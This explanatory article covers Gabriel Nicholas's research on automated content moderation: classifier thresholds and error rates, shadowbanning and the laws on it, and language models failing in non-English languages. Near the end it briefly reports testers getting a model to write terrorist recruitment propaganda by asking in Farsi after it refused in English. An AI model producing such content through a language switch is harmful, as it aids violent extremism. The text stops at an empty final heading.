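# Gabriel Nicholas on automated content moderation and its risks to speech

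## Who is Gabriel Nicholas, and how do platforms moderate speech automatically?

Gabriel Nicholas is a technology policy researcher who has written about the software that social media companies use to moderate what people post. From 2022 to 2024, he was a research fellow at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit in Washington, D.C. There he argued that this software makes mistakes that outsiders cannot see, and that these mistakes affect some speakers more than others. He also argued that language models, the technology behind chatbots, have the same problems. He now works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models.

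Content moderation means a platform's decisions to remove, hide, label or leave up what its users post. Large platforms receive far more posts than their staff could read, so software does much of the sorting. Its errors can silence someone who broke no rule, or leave up a threat or a call to violence.

### Career and writings

Nicholas trained as a software engineer and has a master's degree in information management and systems from the University of California, Berkeley. Before CDT, he was a joint research fellow at New York University's Information Law Institute, part of the law school, and its Center for Cybersecurity. His interest in explaining what algorithms do goes back to that time. *Explaining Algorithmic Decisions* (Nicholas, 2020), a law review article, opens with the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations by ten percent, which took teams of engineers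 three years to win. At CDT, he described his research focus as AI explainability in content moderation, which concerns whether anyone can say why a system treated a post as it did.

His main writings on moderation from the CDT years are these:

- 2022: CDT's *Shedding Light on Shadowbanning*, a report on platforms that hide or demote a user's posts without telling the user.
- 2022: Nicholas's *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem*, an essay in *The Atlantic* on the same subject for general readers.
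- May 2023: Nicholas and Bhatia's *Lost in Translation*, a CDT report on using large language models to analyse text in languages other than English.
- September 2023: Nicholas and Bhatia's *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*, a journal commentary on who should pay to improve those systems.

In 2024 he turned to AI companies and to researcher access, which means giving independent researchers the data they would need to check what such companies do.

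Lawfare's contributor page on Nicholas now lists him as a member of Anthropic's Product Public Policy team. His published work from there concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. In an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Nicholas (2025) discussed the policy problems that agents raise. He and nineteen others also wrote Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which used nearly a million agent actions to estimate how much risk agents take and how closely people supervise them. Neither deals with content moderation. His arguments about moderation therefore date from his time at CDT and aren't evidence of Anthropic's position.

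Aliya Bhatia, a policy analyst at CDT, co-wrote both 2023 papers with Nicholas, and *Lost in Translation* includes a notice that its views are CDT's.

Nicholas mostly synthesised other people's measurements of how often automated moderation systems go wrong, rather than running a system and counting its errors himself. The error rates he cites are therefore only as reliable as the studies they come from. *Lost in Translation* gathers studies by computational linguists and statements by technology companies for policymakers, because discussion of the newer models had stayed inside computer science departments and company publicity. His own data come from the shadowbanning project, for which he conducted interviews and worked with the firm Edge Research to survey American social media users (CDT's *Social Media Shadowbanning Survey*, 2022).

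He also built on two earlier CDT reports. In *Mixed Messages?*, Duarte, Llanso and Loup (2018; first issued by CDT in 2017) reviewed programs that sort text and found that they had limited ability to parse meaning or detect a speaker's intent. Policymakers were then calling on platforms to find hate speech and terrorist propaganda. According to the paper, these policymakers wrongly assumed that software could do at a large scale the careful reading that people do at a small one. In *Do You See What I See?*, Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó (2021) extended the review to images, audio and video. Their most relevant point here is that a claim of "99.9% accuracy" means practically nothing when harmful posts are rare.

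### How a classifier reaches a decision

Shenkman and colleagues divide the automated tools into two families, matching and prediction. A matching tool reduces each image or video to a short string called a hash, which works like a fingerprint, and compares it with a database of hashes from known child abuse material, terrorist propaganda or copyrighted work. Changing the shade of one pixel defeats the strictest kind of hash, so "perceptual" hashes, which tolerate small alterations, usually work better. Neither kind takes context into account, so a matching tool can't distinguish a terrorist recruiter's post from a news programme's post of the same clip.

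Prediction methods deal with posts that nobody has seen before, and most of Nicholas's argument concerns them. The usual tool is a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples that scores how likely a post is to break a given rule. Nicholas and Bhatia use a spam filter to explain the traditional method. A developer gathers many emails, and people label each one as spam or not spam. The developer trains a program on some of these emails, adjusting it until its predictions match the labels, and uses the rest to test how well it classifies new messages. Developers build hate speech classifiers the same way, using posts instead of emails.

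The program learns only from those labels, so careless labelling or a narrow choice of posts will affect its decisions. It will also use any pattern that separates the two piles, whether or not the pattern makes sense. Shenkman and colleagues describe an algorithm for guessing people's ages from photographs that had learned to associate old age with not smiling. Such a program can guess many ages correctly for a reason no person would accept, and a developer who looks only at the test result will not notice.

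Once the classifier is in use, it gives each new post a score, say between 0 and 1. The platform chooses a threshold and acts on posts that score above it. It can also set several thresholds. To use invented figures, it might remove posts that score above 0.95, demote those above 0.8 (show them to fewer people), and refer those above 0.6 to a member of staff. A person can review the automated decision before it takes effect, or afterwards if the user appeals.

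### What the threshold trades away

Scores for violating and permitted posts overlap. A furious but permitted political rant may well score higher than a quietly worded threat. If the platform lowers its threshold, it catches more violations but also flags more permitted posts (false positives). If it raises the threshold, it flags fewer permitted posts but misses more violations (false negatives). Moving the threshold can't reduce both kinds of error, so reducing both takes a better classifier or people who check its work.

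When the pandemic began in 2020, platforms sent their human moderators home and relied more on software. Shenkman and colleagues cite a *Politico* report from some months later that takedowns had risen dramatically while the tools correctly detected far less questionable content. This suggests that wrongful removals and missed violations both increased.

Because violations are rare, even a low error rate produces many mistakes. In an invented example (the numbers are not from Nicholas), users write 10 million posts, and 10,000 of them break a rule. A classifier catches 95 percent of the violations, or 9,500 posts, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the 9,990,000 permitted posts, or 99,900. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are violations, is 9,500 out of 109,400, or about 8.7 percent. If the platform removes everything the classifier flags, more than nine in ten removals are mistakes.

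Now suppose the platform raises the threshold until the classifier catches only 70 percent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of permitted posts. The table compares the two thresholds with a program that never flags anything.

| Setting | Violations caught | Violations missed | Permitted posts flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 9,500 | 500 | 99,900 | 8.7% | 99.00% |
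| Higher threshold | 7,000 | 3,000 | 9,990 | 41.2% | 99.87% |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | undefined | 99.90% |

The useless program has the highest accuracy, meaning the share of all posts it gets right. Shenkman and colleagues warned about this problem. They recommend looking at precision together with recall, though they add that rare content makes these measures difficult too. Recall is the share of violations a system catches, which here is 95 percent at the lower threshold and 70 percent at the higher one.

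Recall is especially hard to check. At the lower threshold, the classifier missed 500 violations among the some 9.9 million posts it passed. A reviewer reading those posts at random would have to read nearly 20,000, on average, to find one violation. Checking the classifier's work is even harder for researchers outside the company, who cannot see the removed posts and, without the platform's records, cannot count how many of them broke no rules.

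A false positive rate that is tolerable for a spam filter can be too high for a filter that looks for a rare kind of hateful post. Shenkman and colleagues report that email providers consider a rate above roughly 0.1 percent too high for spam filters because of the possible limits on speech. The higher threshold in the table meets that standard, but most of the posts it flags are still permitted ones because the posts it targets are so much rarer than spam. In an inbox where half the messages are spam, a filter that caught 95 percent of the spam and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the rest would have a precision of 99.9 percent.

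The harm from low precision depends on what the platform does with flagged posts. If it sends all 109,400 to reviewers and removes nothing until they have looked, its staff read about 1 percent of all posts and can still find up to 95 percent of the violations. A precision of 8.7 percent is quite good for choosing which posts to review, but very poor for automatic removal. Review costs money, though, and a platform can save that money by removing flagged posts automatically.

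### From single-purpose classifiers to language models

Older classifiers each handled a narrow task. A platform that built a separate classifier for every combination of ten types of harm and fifty languages would have needed five hundred, each with its own labelled examples. It could not safely train one and use it everywhere because, as CDT's *Mixed Messages?* (2018) had pointed out, text tools perform best in the domain developers trained them for.

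In their September 2023 commentary, Nicholas and Bhatia described a "paradigm shift" in automated moderation. Five years earlier, they wrote, social media companies had generally trained a separate classifier for each language and type of harmful content. Now many companies adapted existing general-purpose language models instead. Vendors had begun to sell moderation services that used OpenAI's GPT-4, and some platforms had adopted multilingual language models, which learn from text in many languages at once.

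Developers first train a language model to predict words from the words around them, a task unrelated to moderation. Given a sentence about a bad student who used to skip something, the model should assign a high probability to "class", a low one to "rope" and almost none to "clamoring". By doing this across an enormous body of text, it learns a great deal about which words and sentences go together. Developers can then adapt it to a specific job by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on a small set of labelled examples. Someone who wants a spam filter, for example, can fine-tune BERT, a model that Google built in 2018, on a handful of labelled emails. The new filter is better than older ones at catching spam that is worded differently from the examples, because the model learned about language from far more text than those emails.

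Language models also became better at using context. Early models had to read text in sequence, which limited how much text they could learn from, and they struggled to interpret a word using the rest of its sentence. In Nicholas and Bhatia's example, a model fine-tuned to spot suicidal thoughts might have trouble telling "I just wish I was dead" from "omg I'm dead". In 2017 Google researchers published a design called the transformer, which processes text in parallel. Models could then train on much more text and learn associations between whole sequences of words. With enough training, a model may need only a few labelled examples for a new task (few-shot learning) or none (zero-shot learning). This saves platforms a lot of money, because they would otherwise have to pay people to label posts for each new rule.

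None of this removes the problem of rare violations. The platform still has to decide what to do with a fine-tuned model's score, and a small error rate across millions of permitted posts still produces many mistakes. A better model lowers the error rates, but how much has to be measured.

Nicholas and Bhatia also worried that so many products now depended on so few models. Training BERT from scratch cost a few thousand dollars in computing power, while models the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 or Google's PaLM cost millions or tens of millions. Most developers therefore build on a model that a large company has already trained, and a fault in that model can persist in every application that uses it, whereas badly labelled examples would previously have spoiled only one classifier. They added that even when a company publishes a model for anyone to inspect, its size and complexity prevent researchers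 from understanding how it reaches an individual decision. A company may therefore be unable to give a user a real explanation of why a post disappeared, even if it is willing to.

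## Why does he think hidden moderation harms speech?

A user who learns that a platform has removed a post can appeal, or at least complain. In 2022, Nicholas turned to shadowbanning in a CDT report and an *Atlantic* essay, both of which deal with moderation decisions that users never learn about.

In the early 2000s, "shadowbanning" meant that a web forum's moderators hid the posts of trolls and spammers from everyone except the people who wrote them. Nicholas recounts that during the 2010s, people began to use the word for many kinds of undisclosed suppression, such as leaving a username out of search results or a video off a hashtag page. This caused confusion because companies could truthfully deny the old practice while users were complaining about the newer ones.

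### From a drop in views to a theory of persecution

Nicholas's argument begins with the user's uncertainty about why few people see a post. The platform may have demoted it, or it may just be dull. Leerssen (2023), in *An end to shadow banning?*, explains why demotion is much harder to notice than removal. Removal stops all views and likes, and the author can confirm it by logging out or asking a friend to look. A demoted post still gets some views, and its traffic could also have fallen because the audience lost interest, rivals posted something better, or the platform changed its ranking for everyone. Most platforms show users little more than total views and likes, which is too little to tell these causes apart.

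Some companies deny shadowbanning. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in 2020 that "Shadowbanning is not a thing." Twitter's 2018 denial covered only posts that nobody but their author could find, not posts that were demoted. CDT called such definitions misleadingly narrow and concluded that many platforms probably do shadowban in the broader sense. According to Gillespie's *Do Not Recommend* (2022), YouTube and Facebook have most clearly acknowledged reducing the visibility of posts, under what they call "borderline content" policies.

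When platforms don't reliably explain their moderation, people come up with their own explanations. Nicholas held about two dozen interviews with people who thought a platform had shadowbanned them, or who worked with such people. They repeatedly told him that they felt cut off from online discussion and targeted by a mysterious cabal for breaking a rule they hadn't known about. He argues that this suspicion spreads to content moderation in general, helps those who want platforms to stop moderating, and encourages politicians to write laws that would protect hate speech and disinformation along with everything else. Donald Trump complained of shadowbanning in his speech near the Capitol on January 6, 2021, and said it should be illegal.

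Secrecy also prevents the public from objecting to bad rules. In 2020 *The Intercept* published leaked documents in which TikTok told moderators to keep videos out of the "For You" feed if they showed people with "ugly facial looks" or run-down housing. TikTok says it has retired those standards. Users could not have protested against them before the leak, because nobody outside the company knew they existed. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2025) calls unannounced reductions in visibility a form of "silent censorship" that excludes diverse voices from public debate.

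The weakest step in the argument is the claim that secrecy causes the distrust. Nicholas chose his interviewees because they already suspected shadowbanning or worked with people who did, and people who dislike a company may be quicker to blame it when a post does badly. His history of the Republican complaints also suggests that distrust can come first. He notes that many conservatives already believed Twitter was suppressing them before *Vice* reported in 2018 that its search box had stopped suggesting the names of several prominent Republicans. Twitter attributed this to a bug that affected hundreds of thousands of users of all political views. Still, secrecy makes such a belief hard to dislodge, because a company that hides its decisions can't easily disprove an accusation.

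### What the survey measured

The questionnaire, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Social Media Shadowbanning Survey* (2021), was for people aged 18 to 69 who visited social media at least a few times a week. Respondents could say either that they had known a platform was secretly blocking their profile or posts or that they only suspected it, and both answers counted as belief. According to MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned*, 9.2 percent of social media users believed it had happened to them in the past year. The figure was 8.1 percent for Facebook, 4.1 percent for Twitter, 3.8 percent for Instagram and 3.2 percent for TikTok.

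Those who believed it were disproportionately male, Republican, Hispanic or non-cisgender (having a gender different from the one assigned at birth). When asked why they thought the platform had done it, 39 percent named their political views and 29 percent their positions on social issues. They could choose more than one reason, and the list also included nudity, hate speech and breaking the site's rules.

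These percentages come from a fairly small group. According to Built In's *What Is a Shadowban and Why Does It Matter?*, 274 of the 1,205 people surveyed believed that a platform had shadowbanned them. That is 23 percent, far more than 9.2 percent, probably because CDT set a quota of 300 recent believers to have enough of them to study, then estimated their share of all users separately. In a simple random sample of 274 people, the 39 percent figure would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. Comparisons among smaller groups of believers would be even less certain.

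The questionnaire's wording may also have affected the count. It described posts that a platform had "blocked" from public view or from other users' feeds. Someone who suspected that a platform was only showing their posts to fewer people might have answered no, although Nicholas counts that as shadowbanning too.

He also reports that 81 percent of users thought shadowbanning could be justified in some cases, and suggests that a limited version might win broad support. The figure probably comes from a question that asked which kinds of content and behaviour a platform could acceptably shadowban, with options including hate speech, copyright infringement and criminal activity. Anyone who chose at least one option would have counted towards the 81 percent. The options did not include probing a platform's filters for weaknesses, the only case in which Nicholas would allow secrecy.

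### How many accounts Twitter really restricted

People's beliefs are a poor guide to how often platforms restrict them, so Nicholas compared his survey with a French study of Twitter, *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2020). Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan tested more than 2.5 million profiles in April 2020. Their program checked whether Twitter suggested an account when someone typed its name, whether the account appeared in search results, and whether Twitter replaced its tweets with a notice that they were unavailable. They counted an account as shadowbanned if it failed any of these tests.

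The researchers began with four groups: randomly chosen accounts, suspected bots, celebrities and members of the French parliament. From each account they moved to the accounts it had replied to or retweeted, and then to those accounts' contacts. Nicholas's figure of "nearly one in 40" comes from the random group alone, in which Twitter had restricted 2.34 percent of about 424,000 profiles. The rate was 1.97 percent in the bot group, 0.74 percent in the celebrity group and 0.50 percent in the parliamentary group. Across all four groups it was roughly 1.5 percent, or one in 68.

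Nicholas set the one in 40 beside his survey's finding that one in 25 American Twitter users believed Twitter had shadowbanned them. This doesn't show that belief outruns reality, because the two figures measure different things:

- The French study counted accounts from anywhere in the world, while CDT surveyed people in the United States.
- The French study recorded restrictions in force when the program visited, while CDT asked about a whole year.
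- The French program could detect only three kinds of restriction and could not see a post demoted in other people's feeds, so its authors say that it may have undercounted.

No one checked whether the accounts of the people CDT surveyed were actually restricted. The users who believed they were restricted and those who really were could be largely the same people, or almost entirely different ones.

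Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023), in *Silenced on social media*, audited about 25,000 American accounts several times in 2020 and 2021 and found shadowbans relatively rare. *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?*, a later poster about the project by Jaidka, Churina and colleagues, reports that 6.2 percent of accounts were restricted in at least one of six audits over a year. That share, measured over a longer period, is higher than the 4.1 percent of Twitter users who believed it had happened to them. The audits also checked whether Twitter hid replies behind a "show more" button, which the French program did not test. Many restricted users may therefore never have noticed.

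In the audits, Twitter was more likely to shadowban accounts that behaved like bots and less likely to shadowban older accounts or those it had verified. This is partly reassuring because most people would want a platform to hide spam, but a person who posts constantly during a protest could also look like a bot. Twitter was also more likely to push down replies from accounts that used offensive language or discussed left- or right-wing politics. These patterns were unstable. For example, hashtags such as #Pride and #BLM were linked to restrictions in 2020 but not in 2021.

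Republicans in CDT's survey were more likely than others to believe that a platform had shadowbanned them, but none of these findings shows that platforms single out conservatives. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights had already reviewed the available data and individual cases and called that claim false in *False Accusation* (2021).

The French researchers also found that restricted accounts clustered together. Of the accounts that interacted with a restricted account, 9.3 percent were restricted too, nearly four times the normal rate. In one network of 703 accounts, Twitter had restricted 45 percent. Nicholas saw a risk of guilt by association, which could silence whole communities. His worry is reasonable, since Twitter had said in 2018 that it considered "who follows you" when judging whether an account took part in healthy conversation.

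But Nicholas acknowledges that the clustering has other possible explanations. People who post in similar ways tend to talk to one another, and Twitter may have restricted each of them for their own posts. The French researchers also took the clustering as evidence against Twitter's claim that the restrictions were bugs. Their test rules out a bug that affects accounts at random, but a faulty spam filter could affect a group of similar accounts.

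All these measurements describe Twitter before Elon Musk bought it in 2022. For other platforms, much of the evidence comes from users who investigate their own cases. Nicholas cites Carolina Are, a social media scholar and pole-dancing instructor who documented Instagram hiding pole-dancing posts from its hashtag and "Explore" pages. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Shadowbanning* (2024) describes users from marginalised groups testing one another's suspicions and sharing the results. Such tests can show that a particular post is missing from a particular page, but not how common the problem is, because people run them when they already suspect something.

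### When he would allow secrecy

Nicholas writes that shadowbanning is in some cases a "necessary evil." He gives the example of an extremist who posts every misspelling of a racial slur to see which one gets past the filter. If the platform announced each removal, the extremist would learn which spellings to avoid. A Russian disinformation network that shares its own posts could likewise use such notices to learn how to evade the spam filters.

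He therefore proposes that platforms shadowban only people looking for weaknesses in their moderation, and that they say publicly when they do so. He thinks this general disclosure would have little downside, because anyone sophisticated enough to need shadowbanning probably already knows about it. A platform that simply dislikes a kind of post would have to moderate it openly.

Leerssen is more sceptical of the security argument, which he considers largely untested. He points out that platforms have a reason to exaggerate it, since hidden decisions also save them from bad publicity. The platform also decides what counts as gaming its system, and a user who rewords a post to comply with a vague rule may look much like one trying to evade it.

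*Content Moderation with Shadowbanning* presents an economic model that supports a more favorable view of hidden moderation. In the model, a platform that shadowbans attracts more users and earns more than one that removes posts. Users as a whole can also be better off, but only if they share moderate beliefs about how much shadowbanning goes on. CDT's survey gives some reason to doubt that they do, because belief varied with party, sex and ethnicity.

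Openness may not bring trust quickly. Leerssen recounts that in 2018, YouTube began telling creators which of their videos it had barred from earning advertising money. Creators could then compare decisions, and many accused YouTube of inconsistency and discrimination. This was uncomfortable for YouTube, but the complaints were at least about real decisions.

Outsiders would struggle to check whether a platform kept to Nicholas's limit. Tools like the French program can prove that an account is missing from search, but they can't show whether its owner was probing the filters or had just posted something the company disliked. Demotion in a feed is even harder to detect, especially if the platform lowers a post gradually. An auditor would need the platform's own record of what it restricted and why, so Nicholas also asked companies to give researchers data on shadowbanned posts.

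### Florida's ban

Nicholas opposed attempts to outlaw shadowbanning. By the time of his essay, more than 20 states besides Florida had passed or considered laws that would prohibit it or otherwise restrict moderation, and he thought these laws threatened platforms' ability to deal with lawful but abusive posts. Florida's law had come closest to taking effect. Governor Ron DeSantis and the Republican-controlled legislature passed it in 2021, after Facebook and Twitter had blocked Trump (WUSF, 2025). Federal judge Robert Hinkle halted it on June 30 that year, the day before it was due to take effect.

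The law bans all use of "post-prioritization or shadow banning algorithms" for posts by or about political candidates, and it defines prioritisation as placing a post above or below others. This is stricter than Nicholas's essay suggests, which describes the law as forbidding platforms to hide such posts without informing the user. Hinkle wrote in the *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, 2026) that compliance is "literally impossible" unless a platform shuts down, because every feed puts some posts above others.

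The case is still unresolved. An appeals court upheld most of Hinkle's injunction in 2022, but the Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2024. It held that the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, covers a platform's choices about what to show in its feeds, and that the lower courts had not properly weighed the law's unconstitutional uses against its legitimate ones. In June 2026 Hinkle rejected Florida's argument that the First Amendment does not apply when algorithms do much of the selecting, but he refused to decide the case for either side and sent it to trial.

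According to Hinkle's order, the parties follow the injunction against Florida's SB 7072 only as far as the appeals court approved it, which leaves out the duties to publish moderation standards, announce changes to them and disclose view counts. *Another Blow to Florida's SB 7072*, a statement by NetChoice, one of the trade associations challenging the law, is therefore too broad in saying that the law has been blocked since 2021.

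The appeals court objected to requiring platforms to explain moderation decisions to the users they affect. Its ruling no longer stands, so the question remains open, but an American law that required platforms to notify users of every demotion could face the same objection. Nicholas's recommendations asked companies to disclose their practices voluntarily.

### Europe's duty to tell users

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on how online services handle users' content, treats demotion as a form of content moderation. Article 17 requires a platform that demotes a post to tell the user what it did, which rule or law the post broke, what facts it relied on, whether software played a part, and how to appeal. Leerssen concludes that this amounts to a general prohibition on shadowbanning.

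The main exception is for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which roughly means dishonest advertising spam. Neither of Nicholas's examples clearly fits, because the extremist testing slurs isn't selling anything and a disinformation network is usually political. Leerssen thinks lawmakers left out political spam because secret action against political speech seemed too dangerous. He praises the law for favouring openness, but suggests that later versions could consider whether a user has repeatedly broken the rules, or require only a brief notice when a full explanation would help someone evade the filters.

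The duty is complicated to apply because a platform must first decide what counts as a demotion. Every ranking puts some posts below others, and no post has a natural position from which to measure a fall. Leerssen's solution draws on Facebook's description of its news feed. Facebook gathers posts that a user might see, scores them by how likely the user is to engage with them, and then checks for problems such as spam. If a check lowers a post's score, Facebook has demoted the post and can tell its author, even if nobody can work out how many views the author lost.

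Leerssen's definition leaves a gap. Facebook once counted an "Angry" reaction as a stronger sign of engagement than a "Like", but cut its value to zero after finding that angry reactions often went with disinformation and low-quality posts. Posts that had relied on angry reactions all lost visibility. Under Leerssen's definition, Facebook had not demoted any of them individually, so it would not have to notify the people who posted them, though they might see the same unexplained drop in views as people whose posts were individually demoted.

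## Why do automated moderators fail some speakers more than others, and have newer language models changed this?

Automated moderators make many more bad decisions about some people's speech than others'. In *Lost in Translation* (May 2023), Nicholas and Bhatia argued that much depends on the language a person writes in. Companies were moderating dozens of languages with multilingual language models trained mostly on English. The paper's examples included Google's mBERT and Meta's XLM-R, each trained on about 100 languages. Meta claimed that XLM-R could detect harmful content in all the languages it was trained on.

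### How a model borrows from English

English accounts for about 64 percent of websites, but only 16 percent of people worldwide speak it. Six other languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Mandarin, also have plenty of digital text. Hindi, Bengali and Indonesian each have hundreds of millions of speakers but only about a hundredth or a thousandth as much text as English. Nicholas and Bhatia call this difference the resourcedness gap, which also covers the quality and variety of text. Google trained mBERT on 15.5 gigabytes of English but as little as 10 megabytes of Yoruba, a West African language.

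The text available in smaller languages is often very different from what people post. Much of the clean material comes from Wikipedia, the Bible and parliamentary records. Text from the web is more likely to be gibberish, pornography or machine translation, and for many of these languages about 95 percent of it is labeled as the wrong language. For a while, if you pasted the word "dog" two dozen times into Google Translate and translated it from Maori to English, you got a passage about Jesus' return at the end of days.

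A multilingual model makes up for a shortage of text in one language by using connections it learned from languages with more. In their September 2023 commentary, Nicholas and Bhatia illustrate this with the Turkish words for rain (*yağmur*) and umbrella (*şemsiye*). The two may never appear together in the model's training text. But if the model learns that *yağmur* corresponds to "rain" and *şemsiye* to "umbrella", it can connect them through English, where the two words often appear together.

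Applying English word associations to Basque works for rain and umbrellas, which go together in both languages, but it works less well for insults. The Basque word for dove, *uso*, can be an emasculating or homophobic insult, while English speakers associate doves with peace. A model that applies the English association could classify a call for violence containing *uso* as harmless and leave it up. Nicholas and Bhatia offer this as an illustration and don't report a model making the mistake, but they cite a 2022 study in which multilingual models did no better than random guessing at detecting hate speech in some languages.

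The same kind of borrowing could also lead a model to remove innocent posts. Google researchers found that their Perspective model, which scores comments for toxicity, was flagging tweets with the Italian word *sfiga*, meaning roughly "bad luck". Only three of the model's training examples contained those letters, and people had labelled two of them as hate speech, because *sfigati* is an insult meaning "losers". Nicholas and Bhatia imagine a multilingual model making the same mistake with the Turkish word for "unlucky". An engineer looking into complaints from Turkey would have little reason to search the Italian data.

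Developers who lack text in a language often machine-translate some from English. They can fine-tune a multilingual model on the translated text, or translate users' posts into English and use an English model to classify them. Either way, the model learns little about how Basque speakers use *uso* among themselves. Machine translation also produces words and sentences that native speakers wouldn't choose.

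Developers also often test a model in a smaller language with questions translated from English, so it can do well on the test and still fail on what people write. OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 26 languages with translated questions. Writing original tests is expensive and sometimes politically difficult. To build a set of inflammatory posts from Bosnia and Herzegovina, for example, a company would need people who know several languages and understand the ethnic conflicts without taking sides.

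Nicholas and Bhatia go further and say that multilingual models "cannot" work equally well in all languages, because each added language leaves a model less room to learn what is peculiar to the others. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Models do better in a language that resembles one with plenty of training text. When researchers tested mBERT on languages it had not trained on, it did better in Swiss German, which is close to German, than in Estonian, and better in Estonian than in Uyghur. "Cannot" may be too strong, since a larger model has more room for every language, but even a larger model can't learn usage that is missing from its training text.

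### Dialect, context and bias

Two of the report's criticisms also apply to English. The first is that models perform poorly in contexts unlike those in their training text. Some did better at multiplying by 24 than by 23, apparently because 24 appears more often in writing. Such contexts are common in moderation because people invent slang and react to local events. In Assamese, spoken mainly in northeast India, "Bangladeshi Muslim" can be a coded insult that casts local Muslims as foreigners, though the phrase is neutral in many other places. A model would need information about Assam's politics to detect the insult.

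Critics' second objection is that models reproduce the prejudices in their training text. When researchers asked GPT-3 to complete a sentence beginning "Two Muslims walked into a", 66 percent of its completions included violent language, three times the rate for other religious groups. Other researchers found that some models rated sentences mentioning disability as negative. A moderation system built on such a model might treat a post as hostile because of the group it mentions. Neither experiment tested this directly, since the first examined text generation and the second sentiment analysis.

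Nicholas and Bhatia's strongest evidence that these problems silence people comes from two cases of wrongful removals in Arabic. In one, developers had trained a classifier on only a few examples of an Arabic dialect. It misread words such as "gay" and "lesbian", which led to large-scale removals of posts by and for LGBTQ people. In the other, Palestinian activists said that platforms had removed posts documenting human rights abuses because they contained a word associated with a terrorist group in another Arabic-speaking community. Nicholas and Bhatia say neither case involved language models. The cases therefore show what can happen when a company applies one version of Arabic everywhere, but not whether multilingual models have made such removals more or less common. The Palestinian case also rests on the activists' own account of why their posts were removed.

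Another figure comes from internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. In July 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77 percent of the time. Other accounts differ. *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* traces the figure to a December 2020 review, describes the posts as wrongly flagged, and quotes the company as saying the number is wrong. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) attributes the same 77 percent to human moderators.

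The figure probably means that 77 percent of the Arabic posts flagged as terrorist were innocent, a precision of 23 percent, since Facebook is very unlikely to have flagged three-quarters of all peaceful posts in Arabic. Terrorist posts are so rare that a classifier could do this badly in English too. The 77 percent shows that Arabic speakers were treated badly, but we would need a matching figure for English to know whether they were treated worse than English speakers.

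The documents describe a language problem among the staff. According to MPR News, most of the moderators were Moroccan, sometimes relied on Google Translate, and struggled with Arabic's 30 or so dialects. Sending these moderators more posts would not have helped much.

### The case against human moderators

Dave Willner thinks people are bad at content moderation almost everywhere. He was on Facebook's original team of moderators, helped write its first content policies, and later ran trust and safety at OpenAI. In a talk at Harvard in March 2024, he argued that the main difficulty in moderation is sorting posts consistently, whatever values a company's rules express (Iyer, *Transcript*, 2024).

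Human moderators may make a thousand decisions a day, Nicholas said, so they work from a rough memory of the rules and can't use a policy much longer than five or six pages. They get tired and bored, and the work can traumatise them. At Airbnb, where he also worked, outsourced safety staff stayed about nine months on average. When Facebook first sent nudity moderation to India, its rules told moderators to remove anything else that was "sexually explicit", and they began removing pictures of people kissing and holding hands. Older classifiers inherit these problems because they learn by copying people's decisions.

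Willner says that twelve experienced Facebook employees, asked separately whether to report images as child sexual abuse material, agreed only about 40 percent of the time. By contrast, he says GPT-4 matched his own decisions more than 90 percent of the time after he and a few engineers had worked on it for a week or two.

The gap between these numbers is misleading. Willner probably meant that all twelve employees gave the same answer 40 percent of the time. He can't have meant that pairs of employees agreed that rarely, because with only two possible answers, even a six-six split leaves 45 percent of pairs in agreement. Twelve people who were each right 93 percent of the time, and made their mistakes independently, would be unanimous on only about 40 percent of images, so each employee could have been about as reliable as GPT-4. The 90 percent also measures agreement with one man's judgement,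 and he didn't say which languages the posts were in.

His better argument is that a large language model can read the written policy each time it judges a post, as a careful moderator would, and a company can change the policy without collecting thousands of new labelled examples. This weakens part of Nicholas's case, because two badly chosen examples of *sfiga* matter much less if a model works from instructions, and a company could add a line about *uso*. Willner also expects rules suited to particular countries to become practical. But somebody still has to know that the policy should cover *uso*, and native speakers still have to check whether the model applies that line properly.

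Willner accepts that these models will make mistakes and have biases, but argues that one model's biases are easier to study and correct than those of a workforce that keeps changing. That is true if a company looks for them. If it doesn't, a consistent model can be worse for people whose posts it misclassifies. Moderators with different gaps in their knowledge will get some of a community's posts right, while a single model may make the same mistake every time, including on appeal.

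Willner also values the newer models' ability to explain their decisions. *Lost in Translation* had warned that nobody could trace how a large model reached an individual decision. A newer model can name the rule it applied and give reasons, and Willner found that editing the policy in response to those reasons improved the model's decisions. He calls them "reason-shaped answers" and says that for this purpose it doesn't matter whether the model is really reasoning. He may be right for someone trying to fix the system, but a user whose post was removed has more cause to care, because a plausible reason may not be what caused the removal.

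The newer evidence on language is mixed. Nicholas and Bhatia reported that testers of OpenAI's tools had found a model that refused to write terrorist recruitment propaganda in English but wrote it when asked in Farsi. This suggests that uneven performance continued after mBERT, although writing propaganda is a different task from detecting it. EFF cites a 2025 CDT report that found inconsistencies, bias and inaccuracies in labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic, spoken in North Africa, and Kiswahili, partly because too few of the people hired to label posts spoke those languages. Nicholas's complaint about poor data therefore still applied in 2025, but the finding doesn't show how often a current model misjudges a post in either language. In another post that month, EFF said it was still unclear whether AI models would fulfil their potential to moderate more precisely.

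### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

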